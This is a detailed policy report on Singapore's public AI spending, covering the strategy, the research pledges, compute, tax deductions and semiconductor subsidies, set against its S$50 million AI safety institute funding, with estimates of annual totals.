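# Singapore's Spending on AI Compared with Its Spending on AI Safety

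## The programmes, the agencies and the question

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people whose government treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority. Most of its public AI money goes to developing and spreading the technology through computing power, research, training and support for companies. A much smaller amount goes to AI safety, which means testing AI systems, studying their risks, and making them more reliable and easier to control. The government has pledged more than S$1 billion for AI compute, talent and industry, and a further sum of more than S$1 billion for public AI research. Its best-known safety commitment is a S$50 million grant to a university centre that also serves as the national AI safety institute. Comparing these sums meaningfully requires knowing who pays whom, over what period, and how firm each figure is.

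### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and tries to improve testing methods. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and Japan soon followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares these three and finds that all are technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their core work is safety evaluation, in which staff give an AI system a range of tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves, for example whether it would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes also do research, help write standards, and link governments with companies and with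 each other.

The timing was largely due to the spread of general-purpose AI models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Companies were offering these models to millions of people, while governments had few staff who could check what the models could do. The Singapore government's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), published a month after the British and American announcements, acknowledged that "no party has full sight of the risks that might emerge". A testing body without regulatory powers could start work without waiting for legislation. IAPS noted that some analysts think the institutes are too specialised, redundant beside existing standards bodies, or too close to the companies whose products they test.

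Singapore's institute differs from this design because the government gave the title to an existing centre. In May 2024 it chose the Digital Trust Centre, which Nanyang Technological University (NTU) hosts and which had been running since 2022. The centre's objectives, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, include helping industry digitalise and training research talent as well as AI safety. The British, American and Japanese institutes have narrower briefs. The S$50 million is therefore the budget of a research centre that includes an AI safety institute, and how much of it counts as AI safety money is debatable.

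### Who does what

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) makes AI policy and announces many of the funding sums. It was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until 2024, and some documents on the AI pledges still use the old initials. MDDI oversees the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board, which is a public agency with its own legal identity. IMDA is responsible for the Singapore AI Safety Institute. It develops baseline policy, represents the institute to its foreign counterparts, and works with the Digital Trust Centre on the technical side. IMDA also set up the AI Verify Foundation, which develops AI testing tools with companies.

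Research money comes mainly through the National Research Foundation (NRF), a department of the Prime Minister's Office that sets the direction of public research and administers the five-year plans that pay for it. The bodies doing research with this money that matter most here are NTU and the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), which runs public research institutes and works closely with manufacturers. The Economic Development Board (EDB) works to bring companies and their investment to Singapore. It is part of the comparison because the government wants its semiconductor research money to anchor corporate laboratories and factories in the country. Since February 2026, a National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has steered the whole effort.

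The money has to be counted programme by programme, and sometimes within a programme, because the same agencies are involved in both AI and AI safety. IMDA is responsible for the safety institute, but it has also run schemes to help businesses adopt generative AI. It also partnered with A*STAR and the national programme AI Singapore on a S$70 million project to build a language model for Southeast Asia. Marketing-Interactive reported that NRF funded that project, and NRF also pays part of the Digital Trust Centre's grant. NTU hosts the safety institute and also does ordinary AI research.

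### The National AI Strategy 2.0

Most of this spending stems from the National AI Strategy 2.0, which Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched in December 2023 to replace a 2019 strategy. Its two goals are "excellence", which means building a few areas of AI in which Singapore leads, and "empowerment", which means equipping people and businesses to use AI with confidence. The government organised the work into three systems. Activity Drivers covers industry, government and research; People and Communities covers talent, capabilities and a physical home for the AI community; Infrastructure and Environment covers compute, data, a "trusted environment" and Singapore's role abroad. The strategy has 15 actions under these ten headings, which it terms "enablers", for the following three to five years, including tripling the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 and securing more high-performance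 chips.

Safety falls mostly under the trusted environment, which has two of the 15 actions. Action 13 concerns regulation and includes research with partners on evaluations and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Action 14 concerns the security of AI systems against attack. Another action, on international partnership, covers both governance and innovation. The risks in the text range from biased outputs to loss of control over AI, but the stated purpose of the trusted environment is more practical. MDDI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore’s economic potential* (2024) introduces it with the words "To enable AI adoption". In that announcement the ministry listed sums of money for talent and compute, but a set of guidelines on personal data for the trusted environment.

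Two actions in 15 is a measure of attention but a poor guide to spending, because the text of the actions gives no sums. The 2024 pattern has nonetheless lasted. When the government refreshed the strategy in May 2026, it promised to invest in AI safety and security research and to make Singapore a regional hub for AI testing. Yet the chapter on the trusted environment in the Singapore government's *NAIS update* has no dollar figure, whereas the chapters on research and compute do. Some of the promised safety research will take place in new AI research centres funded from the AI research pledge, so a search for money labelled "safety" will miss it.

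### Pledges, budgets and spending

All the large sums in this comparison are pledges, which are amounts a government says it will spend, usually over several years. News reports often blur the distinction between pledges, budget lines and expenditure. A budget line is the amount Parliament approves for a ministry or programme in a single financial year, which in Singapore runs from April to March. Expenditure is the money that has left the public accounts, and it is known only afterwards. It may be more or less than the amount pledged, or come later than planned.

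The wording of announcements about the AI research money illustrates the difficulty. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 Billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), a press release of 24 January, says the government "is making an additional investment". Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said the same day in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* that Singapore "will commit" the money. By May, the government wrote that it had committed it. None of these phrases means that researchers have received any of the money. The amounts are also inexact, since "more than S$1 billion" gives only a minimum, and the "up to" S$500 million within the 2024 pledge for compute, talent and industry is only a maximum.

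A pledge also does not settle how the government will divide the money. In February 2026 the member of parliament He Ting Ru asked what shares of the research sum would go to fundamental research, applied research and talent. MDDI (2026) began its written answer with the purposes of the funding, such as long-term investment and competitiveness, and gave no percentages in that part. This gap matters for a comparison with safety spending because "responsible AI" is one of the priorities within fundamental research, and its share could change the result.

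### How the five-year research plans work

Since 1991 Singapore has funded public research through five-year plans, the first of which had S$2 billion. The plans have been called Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) since the 2011–2015 round. The last two are RIE2025 (S$28 billion, April 2021 to March 2026) and RIE2030 (S$37 billion, from April 2026). A council of ministers and outside experts under Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong advises on each plan, NRF administers it, and ministries lead its broad fields, or "domains". MDDI led the digital domain under RIE2025. NRF's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Report* describes that domain as covering AI and quantum technology together with digital trust and security, so AI promotion and trust research have shared a budget heading for years.

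The total rose 32 per cent, from S$28 billion to S$37 billion, because the economy grew. The Singapore government's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan* puts the new total at roughly 1 per cent of gross domestic product, a level Singapore has maintained for nearly two decades.

Dividing a five-year pledge by five only approximates what the government spends in a given year. The RIE2025 pledge averages S$5.6 billion a year. NRF's report puts business spending on research in 2023 at S$9.0 billion, or S$1.87 for every public dollar, which implies public research spending of about S$4.8 billion. The gap does not prove underspending, because RIE money also supports enterprise and commercialisation.

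Adding the new AI or semiconductor research funding to the S$37 billion would also count money twice, because both are part of the research plans. *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* (Lee, 2026) reports that MDDI's "additional investment" in AI research comes out of RIE2025 and RIE2030. It adds to past AI research funding, following an earlier tranche of more than S$500 million for 2019 to 2023. The S$800 million in EDB's *Budget 2026 Singapore commits S$800 million to semiconductor research and development* (2026) goes to a flagship programme under RIE2030.

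### The headline sums

The comparison starts from the four sums in the table. The US dollar figures use the January 2026 exchange rate, at which S$1 billion was worth about US$779 million (The Nation, *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*, 2026).

| Sum | In US dollars, about | Purpose | Date | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S$50 million | 39 million | Digital Trust Centre, home of the AI safety institute since May 2024 | Grant began 1 October 2022 | From October 2022 | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
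| More than S$1 billion | 780 million | AI compute, talent and industry | Budget of 16 February 2024 | Five years from 2024 | MDDI |
| More than S$1 billion | 780 million | Public AI research | 24 January 2026 | 2025 to 2030 | MDDI |
| S$800 million | 620 million | Semiconductor research and development | Budget 2026 | Under RIE2030, from April 2026 | EDB |

The periods overlap but do not match. The safety grant began more than a year before the first of the two AI pledges, and the research funding spans two RIE plans.

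### The question

Is the share of public money that Singapore gives to AI safety large or small for a country of its size? This report measures it by the safety ratio, which is annual safety spending divided by annual AI spending. A quick calculation from the table gives very different results depending on which sums are compared. The S$50 million is 5 per cent of a single S$1 billion pledge, but less than 2 per cent of the three larger sums combined. Neither figure accounts for the different periods the sums cover, the parts of the Digital Trust Centre's work that have little to do with AI, or the safety research funded within the AI pledge.

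A rigorous test of an advanced AI model takes much the same expertise and computing power in a country of six million people as in one of sixty million. A small state could therefore spend a lot per person and still have a team too small for the work. It could also spend little and rely on the published results of larger institutes.

The calculation starts with adding up the AI pledges and removing any overlap between them. The next step is to decide whether to count semiconductor support, since chips serve many industries. On the safety side, the Digital Trust Centre's grant needs a start date, an end date and an estimate of how much of it concerns AI, and spending on AI Verify and other public testing work has to be added. Both totals must be in Singapore dollars per year before one can be divided by the other. The result can then be compared with other countries' figures, adjusted for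 population and economic output, and considered alongside the tests, tools and research that the safety money has paid for.

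## Counting the money pledged for AI

Most of the public AI money that the government has put a figure on is in two pledges of more than S$1 billion each, made in February 2024 and January 2026. Several smaller sums followed during 2026. At least one of them is part of a larger budget and others may be new money, but the announcements rarely make clear which.

### The pledge of February 2024

Two weeks after Wong announced the S$1 billion pledge for compute, talent and industry development, the digital ministry explained how it would use some of the money. The Straits Times called this a breakdown of the S$1 billion, in an article that the Economic Development Board republished as *Singapore goes full throttle on AI to secure future for workforce* (2024). The amounts listed add up to only about half of the pledge.

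Compute is by far the largest of them, at up to S$500 million. The ministry planned to buy or lease graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculation. It could rent capacity from cloud companies or install its own chips in facilities belonging to the government or its research partners. The intended users were in transport, logistics, healthcare and financial services, and the ministry hoped companies would also invest. MDDI described the sum as money "for a start", so further compute funding may follow.

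The sums for talent are small by comparison. More than S$20 million over three years pays for overseas internships and about 100 scholarships for students heading into AI jobs. Another S$7 million pays for an accelerated master's programme that halves a research degree to one year. It should support 50 Singaporeans over three years, at about S$140,000 each. The ministry also announced a visiting professorship for a first group of five leading researchers, who must spend at least a fifth of their time on work with Singapore, but gave no budget for it.

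Industry development, the last of the three stated purposes, has no figure. The ministry listed a scheme to help digitally mature companies build generative AI applications and a "sandbox" where small firms can try ready-made ones.

The published parts therefore total at most S$527 million, counting "more than S$20 million" as S$20 million. That leaves S$473 million, or 47 per cent of a S$1 billion pledge, with no published breakdown. The remainder is probably larger, because the pledge is for at least S$1 billion and compute accounts for at most S$500 million of it. If the government spent only S$400 million on compute, the remainder would be at least S$573 million.

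The ministry labelled none of the money as safety spending. Its entry for the trusted environment listed only the personal data guidelines and a review of similar guidance for generative AI, neither with a sum. Some of the S$473 million may still have paid for testing or safety research, but without a statement that it did, this comparison counts the whole pledge as AI spending rather than safety spending.

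The government is less certain to spend all of the compute money than it was in 2024. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (2026) reported on 18 November that new American rules require licences to export advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore, or to give those countries remote access to the chips. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that officials were talking to their American counterparts to keep access open. Singapore planned to use the S$500 million to buy chips from foreign suppliers or rent time on them, and the rules affect both options.

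### The research plan of January 2026

The National AI Research and Development Plan has three areas: fundamental research, applied research and talent. MDDI published no split between them.

Fundamental research will take place in a small number of Research Centres of Excellence inside public research institutions. Teo wants these centres to work on long-term questions and share their findings openly. Their four priorities are AI that needs less computing power and data, new methods of building AI, general-purpose AI, and responsible AI, which includes some safety research. The centres are separate from the similarly named "AI Centres of Excellence", which numbered more than 60 by January 2026. Technology companies launch those with the government, mostly to spread the use of AI in business. Lee notes that the new research centres will be fewer, with a larger investment in each.

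The applied part supports the use of AI in manufacturing and trade, health, urban planning and sustainability, and science. The talent part runs from training for school Olympiad teams to posts for professors.

The money comes out of the RIE budgets, so the ministry's phrase "additional investment" is accurate only relative to earlier spending on AI research. The plan's S$1 billion would be under 3 per cent of RIE2030 even if all of it came from there. RIE2025 probably supplied the smaller part, because it ended in March 2026, only about a year after the AI plan began.

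The earlier AI research tranche was more than S$500 million for 2019 to 2023, or about S$100 million a year. The new tranche is about S$200 million a year, roughly double the earlier rate. Neither tranche covers 2024. The safety ratio compares total spending on each side, so it includes the full S$200 million a year rather than only the increase of about S$100 million.

The two S$1 billion pledges also overlap a little. According to CNA's *Singapore to invest more than S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026), the research plan will expand the accelerated master's programme and continue the visiting professorship, both of which the ministry announced in the 2024 package. The master's programme cost S$7 million in 2024, or S$1.4 million a year if spread over five years, which is too little to matter. The cost of the professorship is unknown, but it had supported eight projects by January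 2026 instead of the five first planned.

The overlap could be larger if some of the unexplained S$473 million is research money from the RIE budgets. This is probably not the case, because research was not among the three purposes that Wong named in 2024, and PwC's *Everything about business* (2024) listed the AI pledge separately from a S$3 billion addition to RIE2025 in the same Budget. However, PwC's list is an accounting firm's summary and does not show which account the money will come from.

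### Budget 2026

The February 2026 Budget included a long passage on AI, *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*, but it contains no total for AI. Wong argued that Singapore's advantage lies in using AI well and quickly, not in "building the largest frontier models". Most of the resulting measures directed money or encouraged companies to spend their own.

The National AI Council, a committee of seven ministers, needs officials to support it but has no announced budget. It oversees the AI missions, which aim to change four sectors: advanced manufacturing, connectivity (mainly transport and logistics), finance and healthcare. In the Ministry of Finance's *Annex C-1* (2026), the government promised to "align" its research, regulation and investment promotion behind the missions. This wording suggests the missions will largely steer existing budgets, and the government gave no sum for them in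 February.

The schemes for companies are harder to dismiss, because they do cost money:

- Champions of AI helps large Singapore-based companies reorganise their work around AI, with advice, training and help in carrying out projects. It began with 24 companies, among them the banks OCBC and UOB and Singapore Airlines.
- The Productivity Solutions Grant pays up to half of a small firm's costs for approved software and equipment. The Budget widened the range of AI products on offer, but the scheme is older. AI tools already made up a fifth of its list in 2024, and more than 3,000 small firms had adopted such tools in 2023.
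- The National AI Impact Programme aims to help 10,000 enterprises over three years move from trying AI to using it in daily operations.

The government announced all three without an AI budget. It also gave none for a new AI park at One-North, a research district, or for six months of free access to paid AI tools for citizens who complete certain courses. These measures must add something to annual AI spending, but any figure would be a guess. Some may also draw on the 2024 pledge for industry development and talent, and the government did not say where most of that money would go.

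### The 400 per cent tax deduction

The change to the Enterprise Innovation Scheme, a tax incentive for research, training and innovation, is the Budget measure most likely to mislead a reader. For the tax years 2027 and 2028, a business can deduct 400 per cent of its spending on AI from its taxable income, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year. Mothership (2026), a news site, described the existing scheme as a "400 per cent tax reduction". Read literally, that would take S$200,000 off a company's tax bill, rather than its taxable income, for S$50,000 of spending.

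A company that spends S$50,000 on AI deducts S$200,000 from its taxable profit, which lowers its tax by S$34,000 at Singapore's corporate tax rate of 17 per cent. But the 400 per cent deduction includes the 100 per cent that companies can already deduct for business costs, as the accountants' magazine INTHEBLACK (2026) pointed out. That 100 per cent would have saved the company S$8,500 anyway. The incentive itself is therefore worth at most S$25,500 a year, about an eighth of the S$200,000 that the word "reduction" implies.

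A company with no taxable profit gains nothing from the deduction that year. For other activities under the scheme, businesses can exchange part of the deduction for a cash payment, but the Ministry of Finance ruled this out for AI spending. The government therefore collects less tax rather than paying money out. Economists call this a tax expenditure, and it does not appear in a count of grants and programmes.

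The deduction could still be expensive. If a thousand companies claimed the maximum, the government would forgo S$25.5 million a year. With ten thousand, it would forgo S$255 million, more than the annual average of the whole AI research plan. These illustrative figures are probably too high for any likely number of claimants, because many small firms will spend less than the cap and pay less than the full tax rate. The totals below leave the deduction out, partly because Annex C-1 does not estimate its cost and partly because no comparable tax relief appears on the safety side.

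### Marvel-AI, the manufacturers and Singtel

Three later announcements do have figures, which together come to S$223 million.

The largest, S$150 million, is for Marvel-AI, a platform run by the research agency A*STAR to speed up the discovery of materials. AI models predict which materials look promising, robots make and test samples, and the results go back into the models. The platform can screen and test up to 470 metal alloys a day, according to The Business Times' *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI-driven materials discovery*. The article, which reported the launch on 27 October 2026, described the investment as part of the AI missions.

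Lianhe Zaobao's *新科研设全新AI自动化实验室 加速研发先进材料* (2026) reported that the S$150 million comes from RIE2030. It is therefore already included in the S$37 billion, so some of the money for the missions comes from the research budget.

It is less clear whether Marvel-AI's S$150 million is also part of the S$1 billion for AI research. The AI research plan covers applied projects "driven by RIE domains", and a materials platform for manufacturing would fit that description. But Marvel-AI has industry partners and its own set of supporting agencies, and the reports of its launch do not mention the research plan. In a cautious count, the S$150 million is part of the S$1 billion, while in a generous count it is added on top. Adding it also means counting the full S$150 million as AI money, although some of it will presumably buy laboratory equipment that a materials institute would want anyway.

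On 21 October 2026 the government set aside more than S$45 million over three years to help small advanced manufacturers adopt AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore sets aside $45m to help advanced manufacturing SMEs use AI solutions* reports that Enterprise Singapore, the agency for local business, will pay part of the cost of ready-made tools for tasks such as design, scheduling and predicting when machines need repair. The government did not say which budget the money comes from, so it could be new or part of the 2024 pledge, which runs until about 2029 and was partly for industry development.

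One programme can also look like several when it is announced repeatedly. The May 2026 strategy update included plans for "Catalytic AI Projects" in logistics, manufacturing and wholesale trade. The S$45 million scheme announced on 21 October is called "Catalytic AI Solutions". Six days later Gan announced Catalytic AI Solutions again, this time for manufacturing, trade and logistics. These are very probably the same programme at different stages.

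Singtel, the country's largest telecommunications company, received the smallest sum. Young (2026) reported the grant on 5 June in *Singtel lands S$28 million funding from government for AI push*. TelecomTV's *Singtel’s AI-native transformation plans get Singapore government backing* put it at about S$28 million for a "multi-year" programme of unspecified length. The money pays for hiring and training AI staff and for building technology and governance frameworks.

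Digital Industry Singapore, a joint office of EDB, Enterprise Singapore and IMDA, gave the money. *Singtel获政府资金支持，加强人工智能发展并创造高价值职位*, a Chinese-language report from The Business Times, says that Singtel was the first company to receive money under a new scheme from that office, and that the partnership was in line with the National AI Strategy 2.0, which the 2024 pledge is also meant to carry out. Singtel also plans to train 3,000 of its staff as AI practitioners, the group that the 2024 package set out to expand. This does not prove that the S$28 million came from the pledge, but the purposes match closely enough that adding the two amounts risks counting the money twice.

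There is also a risk of counting the Singtel grant twice. Singtel is one of the 24 Champions of AI, a programme that Digital Industry Singapore helps to run. If the government later publishes a total for the Champions, it may include the grant.

### Where the count goes wrong

Adding up the figures in a single news article can produce a total with no clear meaning. The Reuters report carried by The Nation in January 2026 mentions S$1 billion for research, S$500 million for compute, more than S$500 million for earlier research and S$70 million for a Southeast Asian language model. Their sum, more than S$2.07 billion, mixes spending from 2019 with promises for 2030, because the earlier research money and the language model predate the new plan. It also leaves out the half of the 2024 pledge that has no breakdown.

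Repeated announcements can also lead to double counting. The Online Citizen's *Budget 2026* (2026) ran under a headline that Singapore "commits S$37 billion to RIE 2030", but the Singapore government had already announced that sum on 5 December 2025. The AI research money drawn from the S$37 billion was announced in January, and MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) listed it again in May. That update also mentioned a new national supercomputer and a second round of applications to build data centres, but gave no new sum for either.

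The 2024 Budget produced two largely unrelated S$3 billion figures. One was the addition to RIE2025, for research in every field. The other was in a heading, "S$3 billion for AI and finance", in a guide for businesses by EDB (2024). The AI pledge is S$1 billion of that total, so a hurried reader could take it to be three times its actual size.

Private money can also be mistaken for public spending. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI sector. Frontier Enterprise's *Nvidia boosts Singapore’s embodied AI capabilities* mentions this commitment alongside programmes that public agencies support. It is larger than Marvel-AI, the manufacturers' scheme and the Singtel grant combined, but none of it is public spending.

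Both pledges were for "more than" S$1 billion, but Lee's headline rounded the research plan to S$1 billion, as Computer Weekly's *Singapore to invest S$1bn in AI over five years* (2024) had done with the 2024 pledge. If each pledge were really S$1.1 billion, the two together would hold an extra S$200 million. That is four times the entire S$50 million grant to the Digital Trust Centre, although it would change the ratio of AI spending to safety spending only slightly.

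Exchange rates add a smaller distortion. Computer Weekly converted a S$1 billion pledge to US$744 million in February 2024, and CNA converted another pledge of the same amount to US$786 million in January 2026. In US dollars, the second pledge looks more than 5 per cent larger only because the exchange rate changed.

### A low and a high annual total

In the low total, each large pledge is counted at its stated minimum and spread evenly over five years, and the three later sums are assumed to come out of money already pledged. In the high total, each pledge is assumed to be 10 per cent above its minimum, and all the later sums are assumed to be new money. The 10 per cent is a judgement, based on the view that a government with much more than S$1.1 billion to announce would probably have said so. Marvel-AI is spread over the five years of RIE2030, and the Singtel grant over an assumed three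 years.

| Annual AI spending, S$ million | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, talent and industry (2024 pledge) | 200 | 220 |
| National AI Research and Development Plan | 200 | 220 |
| Marvel-AI | 0 | 30 |
| Small advanced manufacturers | 0 | 15 |
| Singtel | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 400 | 494 |

Singapore's AI pledges come to between S$400 million and S$494 million a year, or about US$312 million to US$385 million at the January 2026 rate. These totals apply only while both large pledges are running, from 2025 to about the end of 2028. They assume that the government pays the money out evenly, which is unlikely for chips, since the cost of buying them falls within a few years. Even the high total leaves out the tax deduction, the business grants without an AI budget, the government's own use of AI and all support for semiconductors, so the full amount could be higher.

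## Counting the support for semiconductors

The annual totals of S$400 million to S$494 million leave out semiconductors, an industry that produces close to 7 per cent of Singapore's gross domestic product and about a tenth of the world's chips. The state pays for research centres and shared laboratories, gives companies tax credits for building plants, lends them money, and prepares industrial land. Only the research funding has published figures for chips.

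### The S$800 million flagship

Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong announced a semiconductor "flagship", a large coordinated research programme, in December 2025. On 2 March 2026, Tan See Leng, the minister in charge of energy, science and technology, told Parliament that the government would invest S$800 million in it (EDB, 2026). The money covers the five financial years from April 2026 to March 2031, an average of S$160 million a year. A*STAR and EDB lead the programme.

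The flagship focuses on advanced packaging and advanced photonics. Packaging combines several chips into one unit, which makes them faster and more efficient. Photonics carries data with light instead of electric current. The flagship also puts under one management existing public laboratories, including the National Semiconductor Translation and Innovation Centres (NSTICs), where companies can test a manufacturing process on industrial equipment before using it in a factory.

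The government has not divided the S$800 million between these laboratories and new research, so the share that pays for pilot lines is unknown. Tan announced a further S$60 million for an NSTIC in power electronics, which A*STAR's *Committee of Supply (COS) 2026* (2026) describes as the home of a pilot line for silicon carbide, a material used in electric vehicle chargers and data centre power supplies. A*STAR had already launched a silicon carbide research line with the same wafer size in May 2025 (A*STAR, 2025). The two are probably the same line, in which case the S$60 million partly supports equipment that A*STAR already had.

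The S$800 million could also grow. The Singapore government describes it as an allocation for the start of RIE2030 and has left S$5 billion of the plan unallocated for later needs.

The semiconductor flagship is one of three RIE2030 programmes with an allocation of S$800 million. Budget 2026 also provided S$800 million for the Decarbonisation Grand Challenge, which funds research on solar power, hydrogen, energy storage and carbon capture, and the third programme is a transport flagship. EDB's guide to Budget 2026 gives the decarbonisation figure shortly after a list of research areas that includes semiconductors, so readers could mistake it for the semiconductor flagship's budget.

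### Research money from earlier Budgets

In Budget 2025 the government announced the R&D Fab, a national fabrication facility for chip research. The Singapore Budget's *Advancing Our Growth Frontier*, the text of Wong's speech, gives a total of about S$1 billion for the facility and new laboratories for biotechnology and medical devices. According to A*STAR's *Committee Of Supply (COS) Debate*, about S$500 million of this is for biomedical infrastructure. The other half is for the R&D Fab, as the factsheet *National Semiconductor Translation and Innovation Centre (R&D Fab)* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry confirms. The facility will open in 2027 and work first on advanced packaging, with shared equipment that small firms could not afford to buy.

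The flagship's S$800 million may or may not include this S$500 million. The government lists the R&D Fab among the laboratories that the flagship will manage, but the flagship could manage the fab without paying for it. The RIE2030 budget suggests that the two sums are separate, because it places the flagship under research for particular sectors and a further S$1 billion for upgrading public research infrastructure outside the sector allocations. This S$1 billion matches the Budget 2025 total for the chip and biomedical facilities, so it is probably the same money. The low count below assumes that the S$800 million includes the R&D Fab, and the high count adds the S$500 million.

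The first NSTIC opened in April 2024 with about S$180 million from RIE2025, according to the 2024 factsheet *National Semiconductor Translation and Innovation Centre (NSTIC)* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. It worked on silicon photonics and flat optics, which are very thin lenses made with chip-making methods. The count excludes this money because RIE2025 has ended, although researchers may still be spending some of it.

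### How the Refundable Investment Credit works

The main published incentive for building a plant is the Refundable Investment Credit, introduced in Budget 2024. It is open to many industries, including commodity trading and professional services. The government refunds part of what a company spends on an approved project, through either a lower tax bill or cash. The Ministry of Finance designed the credit to fit the international minimum tax rules for large multinationals, because those rules reduce the value of ordinary tax breaks.

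The process begins before the project does. A company applies to EDB or Enterprise Singapore, which decides what spending qualifies and sets a rate of 10, 30 or 50 per cent. EDB's *Refundable Investment Credit* gives the conditions for each:

| Rate | Minimum investment | Minimum staff | Type of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | S$3 million | 8 | New or larger capacity in high-value work |
| 30% | S$5 million | 10 | Also builds deeper capabilities, such as research or a centre of excellence |
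| 50% | S$7 million | 18 | Best-in-class facilities, or large benefits for the industry in Singapore |

Any modern chip plant far exceeds these minimums, so its rate depends on EDB's judgement of the project. Outsiders therefore cannot work out a plant's credit from its size.

The company then spends the money over up to ten years. Machinery, buildings and the wages of staff in Singapore can qualify, but maintenance, depreciation and anything spent abroad do not. The company claims the credit on its audited spending, and EDB confirms the amount.

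Suppose a company plans a packaging plant. It will spend S$1 billion on machinery in Singapore and S$200 million on maintenance and on engineers at its head office abroad. Only the S$1 billion qualifies for the credit. The credit would be S$100 million if EDB set the rate at 10 per cent, S$300 million at 30 per cent and S$500 million at 50 per cent.

With a 10 per cent credit, the company can receive its S$100 million in two ways. It can use the credit to pay tax. If it owes S$15 million in each of the next three years, the credit covers S$45 million, and the government pays the remaining S$55 million in cash within four years of the claim. Or the company can choose cash from the start. Under the *Income Tax (Refundable Investment Credits) Regulations 2025* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2025), the government then pays S$20 million within two years of the claim, another S$30 million within three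 and the last S$50 million within four.

The company does not keep the full benefit. *Refundable Investment Credit (RIC)*, published by the Inland Revenue Authority of Singapore, explains that the credit is treated as a government grant, so a company cannot also claim tax relief on the part of the machinery that the credit has paid for. Here that part is S$100 million, so at the corporate tax rate of 17 per cent the lost relief costs the company S$17 million and leaves a net benefit of S$83 million. The government can also take the credit back if the company fails to make the investment or hire the staff it promised.

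The credit pays out even when a company has no taxable profit, unlike the 400 per cent deduction for AI spending, so it is much closer to a grant and belongs in a full count of public support. The government has published the rules but no total for chip makers. It added S$2 billion to the National Productivity Fund in 2024 to support the credit and other investment promotion, according to EDB's *Budget 2024 new refundable investment credit for high-value economic activities* (2024), and a further S$3 billion in 2025. Neither sum is split by industry.

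### What is known about particular plants

Announcements of new plants usually give the company's investment but few details of the public contribution. The American memory maker Micron is building a factory in Singapore for NAND, the type of memory that stores data in phones and data centres. Converge Digest's *Micron breaks ground on $24B advanced wafer fab in Singapore* puts the planned investment at about US$24 billion over ten years, or S$31 billion at the January 2026 rate. Micron thanked the government, EDB and JTC, the state's industrial landlord, for their support but did not give an amount. *Advanced wafer fabrication deployment strengthens Singapore memory manufacturing*, in the trade publication Industry Asia Pacific, says that EDB's role includes economic incentives but also gives no amount.

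If all S$31 billion of Micron's spending qualified for the lowest rate of credit, 10 per cent, the government would owe the company S$3.1 billion, or S$310 million a year. The annual amount is more than three-quarters of the low estimate for all AI spending. This example illustrates how large the missing figures could be, but Micron has not said that it receives the credit, and some of its spending would not qualify.

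More is known about who is financing the plant that Taiwan's Vanguard International Semiconductor and the Dutch company NXP are building. NXP's *VSMC to begin construction of 300mm fab in second half of 2024* (2024) gives a total of about US$7.8 billion and includes thanks to the governments of Taiwan, Singapore and other countries for their support. Vanguard is putting in US$2.4 billion and NXP US$1.6 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest, and the partners have agreed to contribute another US$1.9 billion. The companies expect the remaining US$1.9 billion or so, including loans, to come from third parties. They did not name these third parties, so it is unclear whether a Singapore agency is among them.

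Singapore lends public money to chip makers. Law Insider, a website that collects contracts, has an agreement in which EDB offers a company a loan of up to S$1.541 billion. The site masks the name of the borrower, which is probably GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker with a large Singapore operation. *Credit market positioning*, an unofficial summary of that company's accounts, lists a 2021 loan from EDB at 1.40 per cent interest, due in 2041.

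The subsidy in a loan is the interest the borrower saves, because the borrower has to repay the principal. If a company borrowed the full S$1.541 billion at 1.40 per cent when a bank would have charged 4 per cent, it would save about S$40 million a year. Counting the whole loan as public spending would greatly overstate the support.

The largest figure in the government's own publicity is company money. Chip companies committed more than S$30 billion of investment in Singapore over four years, and EDB's *Singapore drives semiconductor growth, talent and innovation* mentions this in the same passage as the publicly funded S$800 million flagship. Adding the two figures would make the public contribution look almost 40 times the flagship's budget.

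### Is chip support AI spending?

The case for including chips is that AI cannot run without them and that the technologies the government has chosen are close to what AI companies need. Micron is building a US$7 billion plant in Singapore to package high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processors in AI data centres, and said the plant would help to "meet the demands of AI growth". A*STAR makes a similar argument for the flagship, since better packaging and photonics raise chip performance and cut power use as AI systems grow. Leaving out all of this money would ignore one way Singapore hopes to profit from AI.

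However, much of Singapore's semiconductor output is used outside AI. The Vanguard and NXP plant will make chips for the car, industrial, consumer and mobile markets (NXP, 2024), using older manufacturing processes than those used for AI processors. The memory that Micron makes in Singapore goes into mobile devices and smart home systems as well as data centres (Fortune, 2025). A new committee is exploring photonics for medical tools as well as faster data transmission, according to the Singapore Semiconductor Industry Association's *Singapore launches photonics committee, engages overseas semiconductor firms*.

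The support also began long before the AI boom. Micron has operated in Singapore since 1998, and the government's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030* factsheets say the country's chip research began more than three decades ago. AI demand may have made the flagship larger, but Singapore would very likely have a chip programme without it.

In its RIE2030 plan, the government treats AI and semiconductors separately. It estimates that about 7 per cent of RIE2025 funding went to work explicitly linked to AI, such as the AI research plan, AI for science and a medical AI model. It mentions AI as one of several neighbouring fields that could benefit from the semiconductor flagship. The 7 per cent comes to nearly S$2 billion over five years, or about S$390 million a year. This is well above the S$200 million a year counted for the AI research plan, so the AI total without chips may be too low.

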